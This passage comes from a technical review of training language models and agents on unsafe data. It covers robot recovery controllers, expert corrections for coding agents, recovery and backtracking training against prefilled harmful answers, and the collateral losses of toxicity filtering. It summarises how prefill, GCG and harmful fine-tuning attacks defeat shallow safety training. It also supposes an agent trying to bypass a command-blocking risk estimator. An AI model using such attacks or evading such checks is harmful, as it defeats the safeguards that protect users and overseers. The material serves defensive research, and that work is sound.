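The last column is the fairer comparison for a developer starting from scratch, because the recovery controller also fell while learning. A developer who reuses the controller across many training runs gets closer to the larger reductions.

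The Ant results are the most relevant to filtering, because the Ant's recovery controller was unreliable and 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall. SafeExplorer reached a set standard of walking in all ten runs. Versions that didn't select recoveries by outcome reached it in at most two runs. When Daneshmand and colleagues then switched off the recovery controller to test what the Ant had learned, it fell 90 times on average, compared with 939 for a PPO policy in the same test.

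This is filtered behavior cloning applied within unsafe situations. The method keeps the stumble in the training data and removes bad responses to it. A developer who applied the same test to whole runs would also lose the good recoveries in any run that later ended in a fall.

SafeExplorer still loses some information, since a recovery that ends in a fall may contain several sensible steps. Labeling single actions, as Amin and colleagues did at Physical Intelligence, could preserve those steps, but it requires a second model that predicts success accurately, while SafeExplorer requires only a record of whether the robot stayed up.

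A bad enough recovery controller is worse than none. With poorly trained controllers for another simulated robot, Walker2D, SafeExplorer had about three times as many falls as PPO. All of SafeExplorer's results also come from simulation, where a robot can fall thousands of times without being damaged.

### When unsafe data makes a robot less safe

Some robots learn new tasks faster with an action prior, a model that is trained on old recordings and suggests plausible actions in each situation. The robot learns to choose among the suggestions. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) tested how unsafe recordings affect such a model. A simulated robot arm had to lift objects out of containers without touching the sides, as in the children's game Operation.

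The robot touched the containers more often and succeeded less when PARROT, an existing action prior, was trained on both the safe and unsafe steps from successful attempts than when it was trained on the safe steps alone. PARROT learns by making recorded actions more likely, so including the unsafe steps made collisions more likely. This is direct evidence for filtering when a developer plans to train a model to imitate the remaining data.

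Training on safe steps alone had its own problem. PARROT often gave high probability to unsafe actions that it had never seen, because models of this kind can be badly wrong about unfamiliar data. Slack and colleagues therefore built SAFER, which learns from safe and unsafe steps in opposite ways. In simplified form, it maximizes

log π(safe action | s) − λ × log π(unsafe action | s)

where λ is a small positive number. SAFER also has a component that summarizes recent camera images, so that it can take account of things such as the position of the container.

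The table shows how often the arm touched a container in 50,000 steps of learning each new task. The middle column shows results for a version with SAFER's extra component but no unsafe data in its training objective.

| Task | PARROT, safe data | SAFER's design, safe data | SAFER, safe and unsafe data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,332 | 5,929 | 610 |
| 2 | 307 | 1,576 | 51 |
| 3 | 13 | 1,039 | 10 |
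| 4 | 541 | 5,056 | 455 |
| 5 | 2,414 | 2,796 | 1,707 |
| 6 | 932 | 2,085 | 7 |

SAFER had the highest success rate and the fewest violations on all six tasks, though its lead over PARROT in violations on tasks 3 and 4 was well within the variation between runs. Part of the improvement may come from another safeguard, a limit on how unusual an action could be, which the researchers set using the unsafe data.

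So the same kind of recording made one robot less safe and another safer, depending on whether the model was trained to copy it or avoid it. The second term in SAFER's objective is a negative weight, with the instability described earlier, so the researchers had to cap the size of each update and freeze the term when it began to diverge. A version without the component that summarizes recent images succeeded at most 10% of the time on the two tasks they tried. A developer without the time to get these details right might do better to filter out unsafe examples.

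### Software agents that lose their way

A software agent can drift much as a car does. In each turn, it issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Everything it has written so far becomes part of its next situation. If it spends ten turns editing the wrong file, its history will be unlike anything in the recordings of a more capable agent.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, measured this drift in agents that fix bugs. They compared the histories of smaller "student" models with those of the expert the students had been trained to imitate, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap narrowed slightly over the first ten turns, grew sharply until about turn 30, and kept growing after that.

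The researchers' remedy adapts DAgger. A student started work on a bug, and an expert took over at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one case, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert took over and fixed it. The researchers kept only runs in which the final code passed all the tests. They then trained the student to imitate only the expert's turns, with its own turns included as context.

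The table shows results for a student with 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Further training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 runs by the expert alone | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| With corrected runs, but imitating the student's turns too | 31.8% |
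| With corrected runs, but keeping repetitive ones | 36.4% |

Training on corrected runs beat training on expert runs alone by four percentage points, or 20 problems, and some of that gap could be chance. Scores on this benchmark also depend on the testing setup. A rival model trained only on expert runs had a published score of 40.2%, but Lauffer and colleagues measured 36.4% in their own test. When two models were each trained on about 1,900 runs, the one trained on a mixture of corrected and expert runs solved 23 more problems than the one trained on expert runs alone.

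Imitating the student's turns removed almost all the benefit of the training, even though every one of those runs had ended in working code. The effect is too large to attribute to chance, but it did not appear in a smaller student with 7 billion parameters.

The last row of the table shows why a developer shouldn't filter by outcome alone. Some runs passed the tests even though the agent repeated the same command three times in a row, or read files more than 20 times in succession. Deleting 45 such runs, under 4% of the total, raised the score from 36.4% to 40.0%. In the smaller student, deleting repetitive runs raised the score from 11% to 17% on a different set of problems. The lucky fast drives on the hill road also passed an outcome filter.

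### Finding a use for failed attempts

Expert corrections need a more capable model to take over, and the leading models have none available. Relabeling can make a failed attempt useful for training without one. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) starts from the observation that an agent that fails at one task has often completed another. For example, a user might ask for a supplier below a certain price, and the agent might compare seven suppliers but pick one just above the limit. This fails the original request, but it could be relabeled as a good answer to a request to compare the suppliers.

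AgentHER uses language models to list what a failed attempt achieved and write a request that the attempt would have satisfied. A second model, from a different company, must confirm that the new request fits the attempt. Human raters accepted about 97% of the resulting pairs of requests and attempts on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. Relabeling 3,000 attempts cost about $3.

Ding trained four models in this way and tested them on new tasks from WebArena and ToolBench, which covers software tool use. The models succeeded 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points more often than models trained only on successful attempts. This approach could also help with the *FAILFORGE* coding tasks on which all five attempts failed.

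The models trained with relabeled attempts had more training data than those trained on successes alone, so Ding also trained models on the same number of failed attempts with their original requests. These models did 12 to 18 points worse than the ones trained with relabeled attempts. Adding a note that the attempt had failed improved them by less than one point.

That last result should caution anyone who plans to keep bad data and label it. Labeling an attempt as failed doesn't identify which steps were wrong or what the model should have done instead. Korbak and colleagues got much better results from tags on toxic text, but they tagged individual sentences and prompted the model with the "good" tag when using it. An agent may fail because of one bad decision in 40 turns, and a single label on the whole attempt can't show which decision it was.

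### Failed tasks and harmful acts

Both of these studies of software agents concern failed tasks, and neither measured whether the agents deleted data, leaked passwords or did other damage. An agent that opens the wrong file wastes time, but the expert who takes over can open the right one. The expert can't do much if the agent has wiped a database that has no backup. In the terms of Ross and colleagues, u is small for most coding errors and very large for irreversible harm, so training on corrections offers much less protection against such harm.

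Before relabeling, AgentHER also discards the attempts closest to harmful acts, which are those with serious errors such as catastrophic misuse of a tool. This is probably wise. If an agent deleted a customer's records while trying to fix an error message, relabeling could turn the log into a perfect response to a request to delete the records. Training on that log would, like inoculation prompting, give the model practice at obeying a harmful request.

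With coding agents, harm is harder to detect than failure, because tests of the finished code usually can't show that the agent turned off a security check along the way. In the robot experiments, a violation was precisely defined as a fall or a touch, and a simulator could count every one. Those experiments are therefore better evidence about safety than the work on coding agents, though they involve much simpler kinds of harm.

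A closer equivalent of Recovery RL for software would be a separate risk estimator that checks each command before the agent runs it. A developer could train it on logs of agents doing damage in disposable copies of real systems, much as Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately drove their robots at obstacles. The agent itself could then train on filtered data. But a command's effects can depend on details the estimator may not have, such as whether a backup exists. The agent would also need another way to finish the job when the estimator blocked a command. If it had trained only on runs in which nothing blocked it, it might try to bypass the estimator.

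## Recovering partway through a harmful answer

A chatbot can drift as a car or a coding agent does, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Safety training usually pairs a harmful request with a refusal that starts at the first word, so the model gets almost no examples of stopping in the third sentence of a harmful answer.

### Safety training that reaches only the first few words

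Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this problem shallow safety alignment. They compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma with the same models before safety training. On harmful answers, each model's two versions differed in their predictions mainly over the first few tokens.

Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends heavily on the first few words of its answer. The Llama 2 model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. People who begin by refusing seldom go on to comply, and the model had already learned this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin.

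The probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a request x is

π(first token | x) × π(rest of the answer | x, first token)

If the first factor is close to zero, so is the product, even if the second factor is 1. An attacker who writes the first few tokens removes the first factor, leaving only the second.

Ordinary training does little to lower the chance that a model will continue a harmful answer once it has started one. People who write sample answers don't write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely starts a harmful answer, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

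The model may still detect that the text is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found signs of harm in models' activations well into an answer, and these became clearer as the answer went on. They appeared mainly when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's reply, and much less in the answer's own tokens. Recovery training may therefore mostly teach the model to stop in response to harm it can already detect.

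### Training on harmful openings

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2's chat model on what they call safety recovery examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came straight after the request. Otherwise, it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, often in the middle of a sentence. They also included ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep it useful.

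To see what the model learns from such an example, suppose a bookshop's chatbot must never give away the ending of a novel.

| Part of the example | Text | Counts in the training loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | How does the book end? | No, context only |
| Bad opening | The murderer turns out to be | No, context only |
| Recovery | Sorry, I shouldn't spoil the ending. | Yes |

The model reads all three parts, but training raises only

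log π(recovery | request, bad opening)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that before training the chatbot starts to spoil the book in 1% of its answers and recovers in only 2% of those cases, so it gives away the ending in 0.98% of its answers. If training raises the recovery rate to 90% but doesn't change how often the chatbot starts badly, that share falls to 0.1%. When a customer writes the bad opening for it, the failure rate falls from 98% to 10%.

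Suppose the developer also trains the chatbot to imitate the bad opening, and it starts half of its answers that way. Even if it recovered 90% of the time, it would spoil the book in 5% of its answers, about five times as often as before training. Lauffer and colleagues' coding agents similarly lost almost all the benefit of the expert's corrections when they were also trained to imitate the student's mistakes.

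The table shows how often attacks on Llama 2's chat model succeeded before and after Qi and colleagues' training. The GCG and sampling attacks each have two results, from different sets of harmful requests.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, first set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
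| Unusual sampling settings, first set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Unusual sampling settings, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The first two rows test the situation covered in training. The other attacks are better evidence that the lesson generalizes, though GCG still succeeded almost one time in five. The model became only slightly less useful, with a judge preferring its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The main results don't measure whether the model refused more harmless requests.

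Recovery examples may not be the only way to make safety training affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the DPO training examples. This suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer.

### Taking back what the model has written

When a model refuses partway through a harmful answer, the user can still read the harmful opening. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) taught models to write a reset token when an answer goes wrong. The software then deletes the part of the answer before the token, so the user sees only the new answer. The deleted text stays in the model's context, which may help the model avoid the same mistake.

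Zhang and colleagues took their unsafe text from an existing collection in which each request has a better and a worse answer. Supervised fine-tuning normally discards the worse one. They instead cut unsafe answers off at a random point where a safety classifier already judged them unsafe, and trained the model to continue with a reset and the safe answer. They left the unsafe opening out of the loss, as Qi and colleagues did.

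They then applied DPO, with a preferred answer that contained the unsafe opening, the reset and a safe reply. This might seem to encourage unsafe openings, but the rejected answer started with the same one. DPO increases the difference

log π(preferred answer | x) − log π(rejected answer | x)

Both terms contain log π(opening | x), which cancels, so only the text after the opening affects training. Other pairs penalized the model for resetting partway through a safe answer and then writing an unsafe one.

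Supervised fine-tuning alone achieved little because the Llama model almost never used the reset. With DPO added, it gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of 1,033 harmful prompts, compared with 5.2% for a model trained in the same two stages without resets. When an attacker supplied the opening of the answer, the rate was 2.6% instead of 85.0%. The smaller Gemma model improved less, from 10.8% to 6.1% on the ordinary harmful prompts. Scores on a general helpfulness test rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma.

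The Llama model reset on half of the harmful prompts, far more often than it would otherwise have given an unsafe answer, so many of the resets were probably unnecessary. Resets delayed the first visible word by about a second on average. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests, which suggests that resetting doesn't cause excessive refusal, though the main tests didn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

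Resetting a long answer completely is wasteful when only one sentence is bad. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to go back only to the last safe point. They used a Gemma model to write 128,000 questions and answers with harmful passages and corrections. The harm could be as slight as "He is smart and confident" in an answer about good leaders, which was corrected to "They are smart and confident".

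To correct itself, a BSAFE model writes a marker, copies the offending passage, writes a second marker and then gives the replacement. The copied passage counts in the loss, so this method trains the model to produce harmful text. Training on copies of text already in the context teaches this much less strongly than training the model to write such text unprompted, but copying is still an odd thing to teach when a program could find the passage without a copy.

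In 100 tests where an attacker had started a harmful passage in the middle of an answer, BSAFE cut the attack success rate against a Gemma model from 52% to 9%. A method that restarted the whole answer lowered it only to 45%, but BSAFE had an advantage because the tests had the same form as its training data. Scores on two math tests barely changed, and Sel and colleagues didn't measure excessive refusal.

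The math tests did not detect a serious loss of quality in general chat. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), Sel, Keshava and colleagues report that a model trained on BSAFE's type of data won only 28.2% of general chat comparisons against an ordinary model. They blame the generic questions and weak answers in that data. Their new version of the data inserts harmful passages into good answers, which raised the win rate to 49.4%.

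The new version also replaces copying with a command to delete a given number of tokens. The training target excludes the inserted passage. The paper's formula also leaves the passage out of the context, which is probably a mistake, since the model would then have nothing to delete.

A second stage trains the model on its own answers with reinforcement learning. The model gains 1 point for a safe answer and loses 1 for an unsafe one. It loses half a point for deleting a harmless passage, which should discourage excessive caution. If it deletes a harmful passage and continues well, it gains the full point, just as it would for an answer that was safe throughout.

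The reward therefore does little to discourage the harmful passage itself. Training on the whole answer could even make the passage more likely, although the paper describes extra penalties for repeating known violations. One result suggests that the model relies on deletion. The finished model gave harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests, but to 18% when the researchers blocked the delete command. An ordinary model gave harmful answers to 24%. Scores on general knowledge, reasoning and math were practically unchanged.

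All these methods depend on the developer controlling the software. Someone who downloads the model can block the reset token or read the deleted text. Fine-tuning is another threat. After only six updates on harmful examples, Llama 2's original chat model complied with 87.9% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%, and Qi and colleagues' recovery training did not reliably prevent such increases.

A company that runs the fine-tuning itself can limit how much it changes the first few tokens of the model's answers. In Qi and colleagues' tests, this cut the success rate of harmful fine-tuning from 88.9% to 4.6%. But when Sel and colleagues combined such fine-tuning with a harmful opening, the attack succeeded 80.3% of the time. Protecting the places where a BSAFE model was likely to backtrack, wherever they fell in the answer, reduced the success rate to 7.7%.

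### Abandoning a bad line of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which gives them more chances to go wrong. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the group behind AWR) made several models continue from 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model then answered 35% of harmful requests safely, down from 72%.

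The proposed remedy, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 math problems. Half of the harmful requests come with up to 500 words of unsafe reasoning by another model. Half of the harmless ones come with reasoning by an overcautious model that leads toward a refusal. To earn the reward, the model has to abandon that reasoning and reach a suitable answer. Training updates the model only on the tokens it writes after the inserted reasoning.

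Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with the same reinforcement learning without inserted reasoning. In an 8-billion-parameter model, RECAP raised the rate of safe answers from 79.2% to 98.7% after an unsafe start, and from 72.9% to 88.8% on jailbreak prompts with nothing inserted. The model also became more willing to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, scoring 91.9% instead of 78.0%, and its math scores held up. A 14-billion-parameter model had similar gains in safety, but its score on the harmless requests did not change.

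One variant tested whether recovery needs unsafe text by inserting safe reasoning instead. The model ended up less safe than with no insertion at all, because it could earn its reward by carrying on and got no practice at changing course. Giving every harmful request an unsafe start also worked less well than giving one to half of them, because the model got no practice at starting safely. Recovery examples seem to work best alongside ordinary good examples.

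RECAP's flawed reasoning is fixed in advance, so it may differ from the mistakes the trained model makes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET* (not the group behind the reset token), collect the model's own mistakes during training, much as DAgger collects a policy's:

1. The model reasons about a request, and a safety classifier checks the reasoning token by token.
2. If the reasoning becomes unsafe, the program cuts it off at the first unsafe token and stores it.
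3. The model later starts again from the stored passage, and earns a reward if its final answer is safe.
4. New failures replace the oldest ones, so that the collection keeps up with the model.

The stored passage is again only context. When the model starts from scratch, however, the reward depends only on the final answer, so training can reinforce unsafe reasoning that happens to lead to a good answer. The same is true of RECAP. On harmless requests, the model earns a reward only if it answers, which discourages blanket refusal.

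The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Original | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to jailbreak prompts | 56.0% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe after 50 tokens of its own unsafe reasoning | 7.5% | 56.6% | 60.4% | 87.7% |
| Safe after all of its own unsafe reasoning | 2.8% | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.1% |
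| Harmless but alarming requests answered | 98.8% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| Math problems solved | 91.6% | 91.7% | 91.8% | 91.8% |

Self-ReSET greatly improved recovery but also led to about two more refusals per hundred harmless requests. The comparison with RECAP is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild that method from its description. RECAP's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning was clearer on the two other models they tested.

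Recovery remained unreliable in weaker models. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Self-ReSET answered safely only 39.7% of the time after a full passage of its own unsafe reasoning, and 23.5% of the time after reasoning that an attacker had written to make a harmful request look respectable. One possible reason is that the classifier missed some unsafe passages, about a third of them in a separate check, and the model can't learn to recover from failures that the program never stores.

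### Recovery training after filtered pretraining

Most of these methods give the model harmful text to respond to and compute the loss only on the response. BSAFE's copied passages are the clearest exception, and its successor dropped them. The amounts are also tiny compared with pretraining data. Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests, and training the reset token took 1,367 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. A developer who wants a model that can recover may therefore not need to leave abusive or dangerous text in the pretraining data. It can filter out that text and add the harmful openings in post-training.

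That assumes a filtered model learns from such examples as easily as an unfiltered one, which no published study appears to have tested. A direct test would give the same recovery training to two models that differed only in whether their pretraining data had been filtered. Qi and colleagues' result can't substitute for this test, because they used Llama 2, whose pretraining data Meta had chosen not to filter further, and started from a version that had already been through extensive safety training.

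The closest evidence gives some reason for concern. *Deep Ignorance* cites two earlier studies in which models trained on data filtered to remove toxic or harmful text, and then fine-tuned for safety, were sometimes easier to attack through their prompts than unfiltered models. When Li and colleagues tested Safety Reflection Pretraining, they found that SafeLM, whose developers filtered and rewrote its pretraining data, was still vulnerable once an attacker had begun its answer. But none of this work compared how well filtered and unfiltered models learn from recovery examples.

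Reflection used both filtering and recovery examples to train Beam. The company trained a separate model for safety and then merged what it had learned with the skills of another model, but there is no version of Beam trained on unfiltered data to compare it with.

Whether a filtered model can learn to recover partway through a harmful answer probably depends on what the filter removed. Models trained on less toxic text were worse at detecting abuse even after fine-tuning, so a few hundred recovery examples may not be enough to teach them to stop partway through an insult. The results in RECAP are more hopeful. Flawed reasoning from an unrelated family of models worked almost as well as reasoning from a related one, so a model can evidently learn to recover from text it would not have written itself.

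For hazardous knowledge, the openings don't need to contain any working details. A sentence that promises instructions for a weapon may be enough to teach the model to stop there, and leaving out the instructions avoids putting back what the filter removed. Self-ReSET could pose even less of a problem, because a filtered model's own attempts would contain only what it already knew.

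## What harmless text and skills are removed along with the unsafe

A model trained on filtered data may lack knowledge that has nothing to do with harm. Filters score words and phrases that often appear in abuse or in dangerous documents, but the same words also appear in news reports, medical advice, court records and accounts by people who were abused.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why toxicity classifiers wrongly flag text by or about minorities in particular. The people who label the training examples often don't know African American English and mistake it for abuse. Much abuse also targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear in many abusive comments. If, for example, 60% of the labeled comments containing "gay" are insults, a classifier trained on them will tend to give a high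 toxicity score to any page with that word, including a wedding announcement.

### Early evidence on dialects and minorities

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without C4's word list, which deletes any page containing a listed word. The list removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. A rule like this is more likely to delete long pages. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a 400-word page has a 4% chance of containing a listed word, and a 1,400-word page has a 13% chance.

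Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual, and other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. The filter was especially likely to delete pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Most of the deleted pages the researchers sampled that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" were sexual or offensive, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, including several that discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

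The list also deleted 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of C4's pages after filtering and would have made up only about 0.11% without the list, so most of its scarcity had other causes. These could include C4's other filters or the program that identified the dialects, which was trained on tweets.

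Xu and colleagues studied methods for making a model less toxic after pretraining, using the same kind of labels that pretraining filters rely on. One method roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested filtering directly in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after deleting documents that the Perspective API scored above one of three thresholds. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model continued with something toxic at least once in 25 attempts, and each model's loss (lower is better) on the least and most toxic documents.

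| Threshold | Documents kept | Toxic at least once | Loss, least toxic documents | Loss, most toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The first step down brought most of the benefit. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 deleted another 35% of the corpus but reduced the toxicity rate by only three points. These thresholds are very strict, since only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more, the level at which the classifier rates a document as more likely toxic than not. Even the loosest filter deleted 15% of documents, so about 96% of its deletions were documents the classifier rated as probably harmless.

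Filtering harmed the models' predictions unevenly across gender, ethnicity and dialect. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on those about female actors. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Filtering also raised the loss on tweets in African American English more than on tweets in white-aligned English.

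Welbl and colleagues warn that loss can understate this kind of harm. Suppose a filter makes a model 100 times less likely to write a particular 500-token biography of an actress. The model's loss on that biography rises by ln(100)/500, or about 0.009 per token, which would be easy to miss in a table of results.

Automatic toxicity scores can make a filtered model look worse than it is. Of the most strictly filtered model's texts that still scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 30% contained the word "gay". Human raters found that most of the high-scoring samples left after strong measures against toxicity were harmless. A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower the score might mainly be teaching the model to avoid the word "gay".

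### Whom current filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier sorted the methods in the 55 technical reports they reviewed into eight types and ran seven filters on samples of web pages from 2024. They identified the people named in each sample and looked up their gender and origin in a database built from Wikidata. The table shows the share of mentions that six of the filters would remove. "Postcolonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

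| Filter | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Classifier used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
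| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

C4's word list removed women almost twice as often as men. Some of this gap arises because such filters are meant to remove pornography, and the most common occupation among the Western women whom the lists and classifiers removed was pornographic actor. The Perspective API removed hardly anyone at this threshold, and its removal rates barely differed between groups. Much of the early evidence therefore applies to word lists and very strict thresholds more than to classifiers in general.

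The last row shows a quality filter, which keeps text that resembles Wikipedia. It deleted 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of the sentences the other filters flagged as harmful, so the remaining text was slightly more harmful on average. Longpre and colleagues also found that their models became more toxic after quality filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only people well known enough to be in Wikidata and didn't train any models, so their results show what is removed but not how much its removal harms a model.

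The 2026 audit *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* tested four filters and three guardrails, classifiers that check requests and answers while a model is in use. C4's word list flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 61% of sentences mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men. Two of the three guardrails flagged more than 95% of sentences mentioning Central Americans.

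These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't mean that the word list would delete three quarters of everything written about transgender people. Some regional groups may have had as few as 50 sentences, so a few similar web pages could account for an extreme result like the one for Central America.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information (76 sentences). For example, the Dolma classifier flagged an explanation of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. The students also wanted to preserve political opinions (54 sentences), the representation of particular groups (37), the visibility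 of sex workers (22) and first-person testimony (16).

The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% doesn't estimate how often filters are wrong across the web. The students' standards could be hard to follow. They kept an advertisement for escorts in Hyderabad because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented, but removed one for webcam performers because it objectified them. Many developers would delete both. The stronger finding is that people often decide to keep a sentence when they consider what would be lost by deleting it, instead of just asking whether it is offensive.

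Filters can also remove writing that argues against abuse. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) used a language model to calculate how likely a racist or otherwise hateful sentence was to follow each document, and treated a high probability as a sign that the document shared those views. Reviewers judged 9% of the documents proposed for deletion harmful and 83% harmless. Another 6% argued against hateful views or discussed them without endorsing them. The method needs a model trained on unfiltered text, and smaller models didn't reliably find the right documents.

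### Effects on general ability

Losing harmless text may also make a model less knowledgeable. Longpre and colleagues tested this with about 30 question sets on subjects from biomedicine to common sense. Deleting the most toxic 2% of C4 made no clear difference. Stricter toxicity filters lowered average scores by 1.2% at a threshold of 0.7, 2.0% at 0.5 and 2.7% at 0.3, where the filter deleted 39% of the data.

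Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models may have done worse simply because they had less data, but the kind of text seems to matter more than the amount, as it does for toxicity detection. Their strictest quality filter also removed text, yet it raised the average score by 0.7%. Removing all the code from the Pile, 19% of the text, lowered scores by 0.1%, while removing the books, only 7%, lowered them by 2.7%. Books also tend to score high for toxicity, so a toxicity filter removes text that is unusually useful for answering questions.

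Ngo and colleagues also considered whether filtered models score lower because the tests themselves contain offensive text. In one comparison, a small model trained on unfiltered text correctly guessed the last word of 49.0% of passages, compared with 46.2% for one trained on text filtered with a word list. Removing the test passages that contained listed words left the gap almost unchanged, so the filtered model was worse at predicting ordinary text too.

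By contrast, both EleutherAI and Chen and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge with little effect on general test scores. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close to them on everything else.

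The difference comes largely from what each filter deleted. Roland and colleagues removed virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one family of programming languages, which together made up about 1% of the data for their 800-million-parameter models. They sorted the text by source, such as a physics archive, so their filter made almost none of the mistakes a classifier makes on web pages. EleutherAI's word list was much less precise, but it deleted less than a tenth of the corpus, and most of its mistakes were probably in or near one field. Strict toxicity filters remove much more text, on every subject, and most of it is harmless.

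The average score on a general test can also hide a loss in one subject. If a test covers 50 subjects equally and a model drops from 45% to 25%, the level of random guessing, on one of them, its average falls by only 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues saw narrow losses like this in chemistry and biology, and Glarou and Jaggi expect mistaken deletions to remove useful text from neighboring fields. In MedSafetyWorld, the stricter filter also lowered the model's accuracy on safe questions.

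### When computation is plentiful and data is scarce

A developer with more text than it can afford to train on loses little by deleting some. That changes when the developer has enough computing power to go through all its text several times. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, looked at this second case. They took samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and compared training on a whole sample with training on filtered versions of it. For each dataset D, they looked for

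L*(D) = the lowest loss over all model sizes M and training lengths N

This measures how much a model can learn from the data when the cost of training doesn't matter.

Five common filters, tested on the smallest sample, kept between 2% and 50% of it. Models trained with little computation did better on the filtered data. But with more computation, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. Adding pages with their words in random order also helped the larger models, perhaps because a scrambled page about France still puts "Paris" near "France".

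Mohri and colleagues explain this with a simple model that has room for r patterns. If the patterns in the data have strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, the avoidable error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + ...

A small model can't hold every pattern in its training data, so junk can displace useful material. Once the model is large enough to hold every pattern, the junk does no harm. This result assumes that the model can distinguish the two kinds of text from the input.

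The unfiltered version needed more computation to outperform the filtered one as the sample grew. Mohri and colleagues extend this trend to estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl would outperform training on the text kept by one standard filter at about 10³⁰ calculations. That is around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and they extrapolate a long way to reach it, from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

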